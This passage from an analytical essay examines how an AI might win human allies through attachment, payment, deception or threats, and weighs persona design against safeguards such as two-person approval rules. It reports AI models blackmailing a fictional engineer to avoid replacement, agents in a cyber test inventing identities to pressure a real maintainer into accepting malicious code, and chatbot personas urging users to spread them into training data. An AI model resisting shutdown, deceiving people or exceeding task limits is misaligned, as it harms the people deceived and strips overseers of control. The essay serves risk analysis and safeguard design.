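Trust matters even more when the reward is years away. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel, spied for Britain and the United States from 1961 to 1963. According to Burkett, he had only a promise that they would take care of him if he decided to settle in the West. He never settled there, though the CIA passed money to his family. Governments have a reason to keep such promises, because they will want to recruit other spies. An AI that made the kind of promise Karnofsky describes would have no record of keeping promises, so it would depend more on the helper's trust.

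One of Herbig's cases combines friendship, payment and deception. Kuo befriended Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon, paid for his trips and gambling, and suggested that he could become a partner in a new company. Kuo told him that the information he provided would go to Taiwan, but it went to mainland China. Bergersen knew he could go to prison for sharing it. Without the friendship, he might have doubted both the promised partnership and the story about Taiwan.

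If the methods support each other in this way, making it harder for an AI to win affection could also weaken its bribes and lies. Preventing it from winning affection would then reduce its chances of gaining power by more than a calculation that treats the methods as independent suggests. But trust doesn't have to involve affection. People work for companies they don't love because the wages arrive every month. An AI could earn the same kind of trust by paying promptly for small jobs before offering a larger one, and its tone would matter little.

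### Where the comparison with human recruiters fails

Human recruiters usually meet the people they recruit. In-person meetings made up 57% of the known methods of passing information in Herbig's latest group. The Coinbase thieves and many romance fraudsters succeeded without meeting in person, so an AI could probably get data or money online. Those crimes are weaker evidence on whether a bond formed online could keep someone spying for years.

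A human handler can also claim a background or faith in common with the recruit and offer a home in another country if things go wrong. Kadish visited his former handler in Israel nearly twenty years after the spying stopped. An AI could claim a human background only by lying, and it would need other people to provide a refuge. But it would always be available and could reply within seconds. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, wrote to his handlers in 2000 that he had come close to sacrificing himself for them and had received only silence. However, Hanssen also hoped for more money, which gave him good reason to stress his devotion.

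Police can arrest a human recruiter and question them about everyone they approached. The fear of prison presumably limits how many people a recruiter is willing to try. An AI can't be imprisoned, but its developer could withdraw it. A fraudster whose false name becomes known can pick a new one, but an AI that depended on its developer's computers might have no others to run on.

None of the people in these cases knowingly betrayed an employer or a country for an AI. Some people might feel no obligation to return a favour from an AI, and others might confide in it more freely than in any human. Espionage records can't show which reaction is more common, but researchers have begun to test this with experiments in which an AI builds trust and then asks for something.

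## What AI systems have so far got people to do

In an experiment reported in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) told volunteers that they would get to know two new people over WhatsApp, chatting with each for at least 15 minutes a day for a week. One partner was a member of university staff, and the other was an AI agent built mainly on an Anthropic model and told to pass as human. Both followed an agenda that the researchers had adapted from romance fraudsters' playbooks, though the conversations stayed platonic. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

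Of the 22 people who finished, 46% (ten people) installed the app the AI recommended and 18% (four people) installed the one the human recommended. The volunteers also reported more trust in the AI and sent it 70–80% of their messages. One described its company as "almost addictive".

A gap of six people is small, and the AI partner recommended a productivity tool while the human partner recommended a puzzle game. The staff had only six hours of training, and Gressel and colleagues accept that real fraudsters would probably do better. More importantly, nobody asked for the favour on the first day, so the experiment compares one new friend with another and can't show how many volunteers would have installed an app for a stranger. The volunteers also thought the AI was a person, which makes them unwitting helpers, and the favour took them only a few minutes.

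Criminals already use AI in relationships that cost people far more. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in or for scam compounds in Southeast Asia, many of them victims of trafficking. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that ChatGPT was part of daily operations, mainly for translating and polishing messages and drafting replies. None described an AI that won a victim's trust entirely by itself. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, since forced labour was still cheaper than paying for the AI. Senior staff took over when it was time to take the victim's money. The gangs set the aim of these frauds, though AI may contribute a lot to them.

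### The campaign to bring back GPT-4o

In early August 2025 OpenAI made a new model, GPT-5, the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Within hours thousands of people were posting petitions and protests, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying customers within days.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, 13% described depending on it for work, and some did both. More than half fitted none of Lai's categories. The posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of about four each, so they show how active campaigners talked but are weak evidence about GPT-4o's users in general.

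Many campaigners objected to losing a choice they had paid for. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (28% against 15%), but not significantly more likely to mention grief or friendship. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief at losing an attachment rather than a reasoned judgement about lost abilities. Lai's figures suggest that the protest combined both with ordinary anger at a company. The comments in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) are also mixed. One Japanese user had cried all morning, while an English-speaking user complained that the new model reasoned badly.

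The protest took little effort from each person, and it worked for a while. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to listen, because some of the protesters were paying customers. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, the company announced in early 2026 that it would withdraw GPT-4o that February, so the protest delayed the model's retirement by about six months.

There is no evidence that GPT-4o set out to win this support. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can influence them until they actively oppose its removal. If so, the attachment is a safety problem whether or not the model intends anything. A campaign like this also leaves a public record that future models may learn from. Adele Lopez, an AI researcher who studied some of GPT-4o's most devoted users, at first thought the model had been lucky to find such a successful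 tactic. She later became less sure it was luck, and pointed out that future models will know the tactic works.

These users were loyal to a particular model. One, who had named the AI Rui, wrote that Rui was no longer Rui without GPT-4o. Lai found few posts about moving to a rival service. Unlike the Soulmate users who recreated their companions elsewhere, the GPT-4o campaigners wanted OpenAI to keep running that model. Loyalty of this kind would be far more useful to a misaligned model with hidden aims than attachment to a companion that users can recreate on another system.

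### People who spread a chatbot's message

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) is mainly about people who did much more than sign petitions. Lopez read through hundreds, possibly thousands, of user accounts, mostly on Reddit, whose owners believed they had "awakened" an AI. She called the personas they described "spiral personas" because they were all obsessed with spirals, recursion and their own self-awareness. Most cases seemed to begin with GPT-4o in the spring of 2025.

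The users posted long manifestos that the AI had written, founded forums and websites, and campaigned for AI rights. They shared short texts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, and saved descriptions they could use to restore a lost persona. The stated purpose of many manifestos was to reach the training data of future models. In one conversation Lopez found, two AIs switched to encoded text, so the users passing messages between them probably no longer understood them.

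The users spent a great deal of time on all this. Their earlier interests largely disappeared from their accounts, and they often kept posting after other forums had shut down their threads. Lopez thought the strongest predictors were heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism. To her surprise, using AI for romantic or sexual role-play was not a factor, although many of these relationships later became romantic. If she is right, the number of people who date chatbots would be a poor basis for estimating how many might work for a chatbot.

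TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* reports Lopez's estimate that there were about 10,000 cases in total at one point in 2025, and stresses that the number is uncertain. Her post gives ChatGPT's daily users as 190 million. Even if every case had involved ChatGPT, that would be about one user in 19,000. That rate is much higher than one in a million, but posting on Reddit is a much smaller sacrifice than risking prison.

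The users' efforts reached few people. Drawing on a report in The Verge, Brinsa's *A Religion With No Church* (2026) notes that many of the accounts got little or no response. Some of their owners seemed to be writing more for future training data than for human readers. The personas got people to work for them, but most of that work won nobody over. It may still have influenced later models, though none of these sources shows that it did.

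Lopez considers whether the personas are something like friends asking for help, parasites that spread without intending to, or an AI's clumsy first attempt to gain power. She takes the idea of a deliberate agent seriously because people with very different interests ended up posting about the same themes, apparently without copying one another. However, chatbots trained on similar text could arrive at similar themes without a common aim, and Lopez says many users wanted their AI to behave this way. She thinks the most likely explanation is that the behaviour emerged largely without a plan, through personas that were not malicious.

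One commenter on her post rejects the comparison with parasites. The commenter argues that someone who believes a suffering mind needs help has an ordinary reason to post on its behalf, just as Christians spread the Bible because they believe it is true. Lopez replies that altruism is part of the explanation, but that the AI also encouraged users to feel important. Both accounts are plausible, so attachment and shared conviction can be hard to separate.

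Lopez reports that users most often broke away after the AI told them a lie too blatant to accept. The phenomenon also declined in August 2025, which she attributes to the withdrawal of GPT-4o. Many users carried on and new cases still appeared, but a movement that shrinks when a company changes its default model would do little to protect an AI facing shutdown.

### Paid errands

In December 2026 the home page of RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people, *Hire humans for any task*, advertised more than 787,000 profiles of people for hire. Completed jobs are much harder to find. Of the 303 tasks Mehta and Deshkumar collected on 20 February, 37 were marked "completed", but 35 of those listed no worker. Posters can evidently mark a task as complete without hiring anyone through the site. To test the process, one of the two researchers followed an Instagram page, as a task required,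 and sent proof. The poster never accepted the application or paid.

*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 981 listings on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. Of these, 531 were already marked "cancelled", though YeckehZaare does not treat that as a sign of failed work. YeckehZaare then excluded promotions and other listings that asked for no work, which left 779. The site labelled the poster as an agent or bot in only 72 of these. Those 72 came from just 20 names, and the labels can't show whether a person was behind the request.

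Nearly half of the 779 tasks required some action in the physical world, and posters asked for proof of the worker's identity in 31%. A worker could therefore give up some privacy as well as time, perhaps for a job that never paid. YeckehZaare studied what posters advertised, not what workers did, so neither study gives a reliable count of finished work. Of two competing marketplaces, one had no open listings in August 2026 and the other had four.

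Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reports that an agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes how Reece Rogers, a WIRED reporter, offered himself for $5 an hour and made no money in two days. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic on behalf of a startup. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. RentAHuman's own profile at the startup investor Y Combinator says that the service is now part of "live deployments", including a laundromat managed by AI, but gives no figures for them.

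In all of these cases, the agents seem to have been working for somebody. The beer was for the convention, and the flowers were advertising for a startup. Mehta and Deshkumar found one possible exception, a listing in which an AI persona said it needed a body and offered $90 for the design of a robot shell. It drew 31 applications. The listing reads like an AI pursuing its own goal, but a person could have written it or told the agent to play that part.

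The market seems shorter of serious employers than of willing workers, even for dubious jobs. One poster offered $60 an hour for someone to discreetly take another person's place in job interviews and daily meetings. A related listing from the same poster attracted 72 applications. The poster used the ordinary website and may well have been human, but an AI could place the same advertisement. Applying is easy, and some applicants would probably have dropped out once they understood the job. Even so, the response fits the sceptics' expectation that an AI could find strangers to help it.

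People have also given money to an AI persona. Truth Terminal was a chatbot that Andy Ayrey, a developer in New Zealand, ran as an account on X. In 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin after an exchange in which it described how it would use the money. Someone else then created a cryptocurrency based on one of the persona's running jokes. Truth Terminal promoted it, and speculators drove the coin's total value into the hundreds of millions of dollars.

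Andreessen could easily afford the gift, and the speculators hoped to make a profit, so neither the gift nor the speculation is good evidence of loyalty. Ayrey had trained the model and vetted its posts. Its aim of getting money came from material he had chosen, so it is hard to call that aim the AI's own. The case does show that an entertaining persona can attract large sums even when it is openly an AI.

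### Blackmail in a fictional company

Most of what researchers know about threats by AI comes from tests in which no real person was threatened. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes Anthropic's description of an early test of this kind on its model Claude Opus 4. The model had access to emails implying that its operators would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

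Anthropic then put 16 models from several developers into similar situations at invented companies and gave them harmless business goals. VentureBeat reports that leading models resorted to blackmail in 65% to 96% of runs when they faced both replacement and a conflict over their goals. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* explains that the company had deliberately left the models no other way to achieve their goals. The models preferred ethical options when these were available. The percentages therefore don't show how often an AI would threaten someone in ordinary use. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no real-world case of such behavior.

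The tests come closer than the marketplace cases to an AI acting for itself, because nobody had told the models to resist replacement or use blackmail. But the researchers had written the threat of replacement, the affair and the emails that connected them, so a model might have been continuing what looked like a story. The tests also can't show whether a real person would give in to blackmail, since the engineer was fictional. A real engineer might confess to the affair or report the message, and the blackmail would then speed up the replacement.

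### Lies told to real people

AI agents have since tried to deceive real people without anyone telling them to. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, describes a routine test of how well AI agents could solve a cyber security challenge. The institute ran the test 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test.

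Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. A single agent took most of the actions as part of one sustained effort.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly available software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to appear harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. The agent also wrote to other people directly. One member of the public suspected the code was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment.

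AISI found no resulting harm to anyone. The people involved lost some time but were alert enough not to do what the agents wanted, though AISI says several cases were close calls. The agents got more help from each other than from people. One left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left.

The agents were trying to solve the challenge AISI had set. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. But agents also went beyond the task's limits in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had given them internet access, switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse and not told them to leave outsiders alone. It can't yet say how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. AISI's report exposes serious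 gaps in the institute's own monitoring, so the episode seems unlikely to have been a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that some commentators suspected it was one.

The incident supports part of the sceptical case about personas. A colder Claude would not have protected the maintainer, who was dealing with invented identities and never met the character that Anthropic presents to its customers. The incident also shows that an AI can start recruiting people without an unusual final goal, since a hard task and too much freedom were enough for this agent to try.

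AI systems have deceived people more successfully when they asked for less. In the Zurich researchers' secret experiment on Reddit, AI accounts with false identities only had to change people's opinions, and they often did. The false identities served the researchers' aim of measuring persuasion. GPT-4 also got a person to solve an "I'm not a robot" puzzle for it, but it was carrying out a task that its testers had given it.

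### The cases side by side

The table lists the main means in each case, though several cases mix two or more.

| Case | Means | Request | What people did | Cost to them | Whose aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o campaign | Attachment | None known | Protested until OpenAI restored the model | A few posts each | The users' |
| Spiral personas | Attachment and conviction | Spread the persona and its ideas | Posted manifestos, founded forums | Often months of effort | Unclear, probably no plan |
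| Week-long chat experiment | Trust and deception | Install a harmless app | 10 of 22 agreed | A few minutes | The researchers' |
| RentAHuman | Payment | Errands and online tasks | Applied in large numbers; few confirmed jobs | Time, sometimes privacy | Apparently the agents' users' |
| Truth Terminal | Appeal and hope of profit | Money | One large gift, then speculation | Money they chose to risk | Unclear, shaped by its developer |
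| Blackmail tests | Threat | Cancel a replacement | Nothing, since the targets were fictional | None | Partly the AI's, in a staged situation |
| 2026 cyber tests | Deception | Approve or run malicious code | Refused or took precautions | Some time | The testers' |
| Reddit experiment | Deception | Reconsider an opinion | Many changed their minds | Almost nothing | The researchers' |

People have so far made the largest sacrifices for AI systems out of attachment or conviction. The users of spiral personas gave up months of their time, and Blake Lemoine lost his job at Google after defending LaMDA. But these sacrifices did little for the AI. The GPT-4o campaign achieved much more, even though it required very little from each person. On this evidence, small contributions from many people have been more useful to an AI than devotion from a few. That fits the accounts of slowly weakening human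 control better than the stories in which a small group of loyal allies helps an AI take over.

The record doesn't yet show that strangers would serve an AI as well as loyal allies would. AIs have got people to run a few errands by paying them and to do small favours by deceiving them, but the agent that asked for something serious failed. This doesn't show that loyalty works better, because people haven't tried the methods equally. AI companions have been available for years, but RentAHuman opened only in February 2026. Researchers can't ethically blackmail volunteers to see whether they would obey. The agent in AISI's test had days to win the maintainer's trust, whereas a chatbot's user may talk to it for months.

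None of these cases clearly shows people serving an aim an AI formed itself. The blackmail tests come closest to showing an AI acting on its own aim, but they involved no real people. The spiral personas come closest to showing people serving an AI, since their users did real work for them, but Lopez's best guess is that nobody planned it, human or AI. In AISI's test, the agent chose its own method while pursuing somebody else's goal. That test is still relevant to the argument about misaligned AI, because an agent that will deceive people to finish an assigned task would presumably do the same for an aim its developers never intended.

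The way cases come to light also distorts the record. Lopez could study only users who posted publicly, and Lai only people who used a particular hashtag. Someone who privately does favours for a chatbot would appear in neither study. Journalists prefer strange cases, which makes devotion look more common than it is. Few people would write about a chatbot that asked for help and got none. Companies have a reason to publicise successful deployments and stay quiet about failures.

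Failed deceptions are also easier to find than successful ones. AISI noticed what its agents were doing because security staff saw unusual traffic leaving a research system, and it now plans to check past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed. Staff might not have noticed an agent that had written a friendly, misleading email. If an AI had persuaded an official to keep it running, the official might sincerely describe the decision as their own, and no study of public posts or job listings would count it.

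## Whether persona design changes the number of allies an AI could win

The tone a developer gives its product affects how many people are already attached to the system before it does anything wrong. An AI that turned against its developer after two years as a well-loved companion would have possible allies that a dull office assistant would lack. A misaligned AI would not have to keep that tone, however, and could use a different one with strangers.

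### An AI that picks its own character

Language models change persona easily. While preparing a trial at the UK AI Security Institute, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues simulated users talking to a chatbot (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). Partway through a conversation, the simulated users asked it to talk like a close friend or to act more like a tool. When written instructions had set the chatbot's persona, these requests moved it by about four points on a ten-point scale of how strongly it sought a relationship. A persona that users can change this easily would probably not restrain a misaligned model.

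The researchers also set the persona by altering the model's internal calculations, and the same requests then moved it by less than a quarter of a point. This method protects the persona from users but not from the model itself, because the operator adds the alteration while the model runs, and a copy on somebody else's computers could run without it.

A misaligned AI might also win affection more easily by posing as a human. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 492 people got to know a partner online. In emotionally engaging conversations, people felt closer to an AI than to a human partner, but only when the researchers labelled the AI as human.

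An AI that changes character still needs time to build new relationships, and people who loved the old character may not want the new one, as the campaign to bring back GPT-4o showed. Inside the developer's own product, the change might also attract attention. If a plain assistant told an engineer at a data centre that it was lonely, the message would stand out in the company's logs, whereas it would look normal from a companion app that says this to everyone. A plain persona could therefore make some recruitment attempts easier to detect, provided that somebody checks the logs.

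### Four weeks with warmer and colder models

The best evidence on how a developer's choice affects users comes from the trial by Kirk and colleagues. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) includes it in a summary of two years of work. The trial recruited 2,028 UK adults who matched the population in age, gender and race, and 1,996 of them had at least one conversation. Participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, half of them about emotional and personal topics and half about UK policy.

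Everyone used the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1, at one of five randomly assigned levels of warmth. To set the level, the researchers replaced the model's internal state, *h*, with *h* + λ*v*, where *v* is a list of numbers trained on pairs of warm and cold replies. At λ = 1, the warmest level, the model joked, simulated emotion and claimed to have had personal experiences. At λ = −1 it was formal and avoided any relationship, and at λ = 0 it behaved as Meta had released it.

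After one conversation, participants rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to four points. They never found the warm models more helpful. But their attachment, measured by how sad they felt each week that the week's conversations had ended, rose by about two points a week across all the models. It rose faster with the warm ones, and most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access.

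Averaged over the month, warm models raised this sadness by six points and people's sense that the AI understood them by ten. These differences are modest, since average scores on such measures were between about 42 and 50. A cold persona reduced attachment but left most of it in place.

At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down. Participants could say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately for the same pay. Among the daily users, 44% said goodbye, compared with 28% of people in a parallel study who had talked to the AI only once. The researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies, so the gap does not prove that daily contact made people more likely to say goodbye.

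Warm models did not produce significantly more goodbyes than cold ones, though according to AISI, people who had used warm models wrote more attached messages. Across the five levels of warmth, moderately warm models drew the most goodbyes, but the coldest model also drew many. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other levels, perhaps because some had hoped for a kinder answer.

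Habit may therefore matter as much as tone. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) also suggests this. It asked 89 people to use ordinary products such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot for social and emotional conversations, and their perceived attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points over five weeks. The study was exploratory, and people who had agreed to confide in a chatbot might be expected to grow attached to it.

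Warmth had larger effects on what people thought the AI was. Participants who used warm models moved 14 points towards calling their AI a friend rather than a tool, and 11 points towards saying that AI systems seem conscious. Their belief that AI really is conscious rose by five points, although most still doubted it. A single conversation did not raise this belief. These results matter for predictions of a movement to protect AI, because people who believe a chatbot can suffer could vote for its rights without loving it.

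Some psychologists would object to the word "attachment" here. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies, which found that bonds with robots and chatbots can be personally meaningful but that the research does not show true psychological attachment or a distinct addiction. The main measure in the British trial was agreement with one sentence about feeling sad, which falls short of the loyalty a conspirator would need.

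### What the trial did not test

The participants believed their AI was about to be switched off, but the researchers let them only say goodbye or leave. Nobody asked them to break a rule, hide anything or give up something they valued for the model's sake.

Each week, participants also discussed with the AI whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity, but Kirk and colleagues are reporting those results in a separate paper. Even a large effect would show only that people give small sums to a good cause when a familiar chatbot suggests it.

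An experiment in *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) also offers a hint about whether closeness leads to action. Each extra point of closeness that people felt to a chatbot was associated with a donation about €1.00 larger, but each point of trust was associated with €0.97 more and each point of perceived competence with €0.92 more. Even if closeness caused the larger donations, a chatbot that merely seemed competent might have raised nearly as much. These are correlations, though, and generous people may simply rate chatbots more kindly.

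*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that a brief conversation with an AI raised the share of people signing a real petition by more than ten percentage points. The effect on what people did was unrelated to the effect on what they thought, so a survey of feelings or opinions may be a poor guide to behaviour. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, shares Linch's doubt that results from persuasion studies carry over to the real world.

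A trial of this size also could not find very rare people. Suppose the researchers had asked 2,000 participants to take a serious risk for the model and all had refused. The true rate of agreement could still have been as high as about 1 in 700. To have a 95% chance of including at least one person of a type that occurs once in 100,000, they would have needed about 300,000 participants.

### One ally in a billion users

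Even very rare allies could matter to an AI with enough users. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI has a billion users and 1 in 100,000 would take a serious risk for its persona. That makes 10,000 people. If 1 in 10,000 of them has access to something it badly needs, such as the controls of a particular data centre, the AI can expect to have one useful ally.

Suppose a plainer persona halves the number of devoted users to 5,000. The expected number of allies with access then falls to one half. When the expected number is *m*, the chance of having none is roughly *e*⁻ᵐ, which gives the percentages below.

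| What the AI needs | With 10,000 devoted users | With 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one ally with rare access | 63% chance | 39% chance |
| At least two allies with rare access | 26% chance | 9% chance |
| Committed campaigners | 10,000 people | 5,000 people |
| An errand that any stranger could run | Plenty of people | Plenty of people |

Halving attachment to the AI would significantly hinder a plot that depended on one or two rare people. It would also halve the core of a public movement, though 5,000 determined campaigners could still attract a lot of public attention. It wouldn't stop the AI from getting errands done, because the AI could hire someone who had never heard of it.

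The number of devoted users with access to what the AI needs also matters a great deal. If the AI only needed someone to rent an office, and 1 in 100 devoted users could do so, it would have 100 possible allies with the warm persona and 50 with the plain one, either of which would be more than enough.

A change of persona could halve the number of devoted users even though it moved average sadness by only six points in the trial, because small changes in an average can have large effects at the extremes. Suppose willingness to take risks for an AI follows a bell curve, and a warmer persona moves everyone up by a fifth of a standard deviation. About 2.4 people in 100,000 would then reach a level of devotion that only 1 in 100,000 reached before. Reversing that shift would more than halve the number.

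Adele Lopez's observations of "spiral personas" give a good reason to doubt the bell curve, because they suggest that extreme devotion may depend mainly on the user's circumstances. If so, a plainer persona might leave those users as devoted as before, and the average of 2,000 ordinary adults would be weak evidence about them. Warmth may also affect vulnerable people far more than anyone else, in which case a plainer persona would help more than the averages suggest. The trial does not show which is right.

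The example also treats access and devotion as unrelated. Staff at AI companies probably talk to these systems more than most people do, which would raise the number of useful allies, but they also know how the systems work, which might lower it.

The AI would still have to find its one ally among a billion users. A warm persona might help less than expected, because people confide in cold models too. Participants in the trial rated their comfort in sharing personal thoughts at 68 out of 100 on average, and warm models raised it by only two or three points. AI systems can also draw out what people mean to hide. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, AISI researcher Gausen reports that AI systems were better than humans at extracting secrets in games with 16,000 people, who had a reason to keep quiet if they thought they were talking to an AI.

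### Why trimming the excess could backfire

In the trial, attachment was strongest at moderate warmth, around λ = 0.5, and weaker at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this drop to the unease people feel at a robot that looks almost human. If a regulator banned only the most extreme displays of affection, a company that toned down its chatbot to comply might end up with one that people grew more attached to.

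The researchers scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that newer models were steadily more relationship-seeking, by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model matched λ = 0.28, which is below the extreme but already close to the level that produced the most attachment. A limit meant to reduce attachment would therefore have to make ordinary assistants less relationship-seeking than they were in 2025.

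Companies, however, have a commercial reason to make their models warmer. They commonly train models on people's ratings of single conversations, and warm models have their biggest lead in first conversations. The Decoder describes a related problem that Anthropic found when it searched about 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models for exchanges that could weaken users' control over their own beliefs and actions. The affected users at first rated those conversations positively.

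### Rules in late 2026

China has gone furthest in regulating humanlike personas. Its interim measures took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover public services that imitate human personality, thinking and ways of communicating to provide sustained emotional interaction (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). Providers must prevent addiction and protect minors and elderly users. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, they must also assess a service's safety before launch and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, and report the results to the authorities.

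The user thresholds make some sense as a safeguard against cultivated allies. At the hypothetical rate of 1 in 100,000, a service with 100,000 users would have, on average, one user who would take a serious risk for it. But the measures seem to be aimed at other dangers. Chen (2026), in *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, lists their aims as healthy development of the industry, national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens and organisations.

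California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, in force since January 2026, does less to limit the persona and still allows a chatbot to tell an adult that it loves them. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is an AI. Operators also need a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. For users they know to be minors, they must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images.

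Disclosing that a persona is an AI could still weaken attachment somewhat. In the experiments by Kleinert and colleagues, the AI lost its advantage in creating closeness when people knew it was an AI. But the people who campaigned for GPT-4o knew they were talking to an AI and loved it anyway. Disclosure rules work best against false identities, but an AI that was already breaking other laws would presumably use false identities anyway.

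Laws about AI companions may also miss much of people's attachment to AI. A third of the trial's participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most of them used general-purpose assistants, and only a few used products designed as companions. If regulators apply these laws only to apps sold as friends or partners, the laws won't cover the assistants with by far the most users.

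Developers can cover that gap with their own policies. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, forbids the assistant from pursuing its own agenda by steering users, including through psychological manipulation. In October 2025 the company added a section that discourages language likely to make people isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant. A misaligned model would by definition not have absorbed the ban on pursuing its own agenda. But the section on reliance could reduce the number of users who became attached while the model still behaved well, and that reduction would remain if the model later stopped behaving well.

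### Safeguards that ignore feelings

People who think loyal allies are a main route to takeover have reason to want limits on how AI models encourage affection. A developer could stop its models from claiming to feel lonely, pleading with users who want to leave, or describing a shutdown as death. Sceptics of this view would rather focus on safeguards that work whatever the helper's motive. Marketplaces could verify who is paying for a task, and software projects could check the identity of new contributors. Companies could require two people to approve giving an AI more access or cancelling its shutdown.

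A two-person rule can be compared with persona limits in the same invented example. With 10,000 devoted users, requiring two people to agree cuts the AI's chance of having enough allies with access from 63% to 26%. Halving attachment cuts it only to 39%, and doing both cuts it to 9%. The two-person rule would do better than this in practice, because the two allies would have to be responsible for the same decision. It would also help against bribes, threats and lies, while a plainer persona mostly wouldn't.

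Persona limits would do especially little to prevent deception by an AI that people trusted for its usefulness, like the politician's adviser. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI's advantage over expert humans in short debates came from the quantity of information it supplied, and a plainer persona would not make a model less well informed.

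Checks on payments, identity and insiders are designed to catch secret or unauthorised help, so they would miss a person who campaigns openly for an AI. No bank or security office should be able to stop someone from signing a petition. If the danger is that millions of people attached to AIs will make governments reluctant to restrict AI, persona design is one of the few ways a developer could reduce it without interfering in anyone's politics.

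Insider checks could cover attachment to AI models without any change to the product. Security services ask staff about close foreign contacts, and an AI company could similarly ask the people who control shutdowns whether they have a close relationship with one of its models. This would affect a few hundred employees instead of a billion customers, but it would depend on honest answers, which some staff might be embarrassed to give.

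### What users would lose

In the trial, conversations with warm models improved people's mood slightly more than conversations with cold ones, and people felt better understood. Kirk and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting that AI can offer advice without judgement, reduce loneliness and relieve suicidal thoughts. Someone with nobody else to talk to late at night could lose real support if an AI politely refused to be friendly.

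After four weeks, warm models had made no measurable difference to participants' emotional health or social lives, and the lift in mood had shrunk. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, in which talking to a chatbot may have left people lonelier even if they liked the conversation. Neither experiment shows how warmth affects the small number of people who rely on it most.

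A plainer persona would probably bother new users less than existing ones. Participants who started with a cold model liked it more as the weeks went on. But *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study which found that some users grieve when a company changes the personality of a companion they already know. A developer that wants fewer attached users would therefore do less harm by launching a plain model than by making a beloved one colder. Waiting also makes the change harder, because each month there are more people who would be hurt by it and might oppose it.

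Some companies let users choose between a friendly tone and a businesslike one. This respects users' preferences, and making the businesslike tone the default would lower average attachment. But the people most inclined to love an AI would be the most likely to switch to the friendly tone. The number of potential campaigners might therefore fall, while the few who would take serious risks for the AI stayed as devoted as before.
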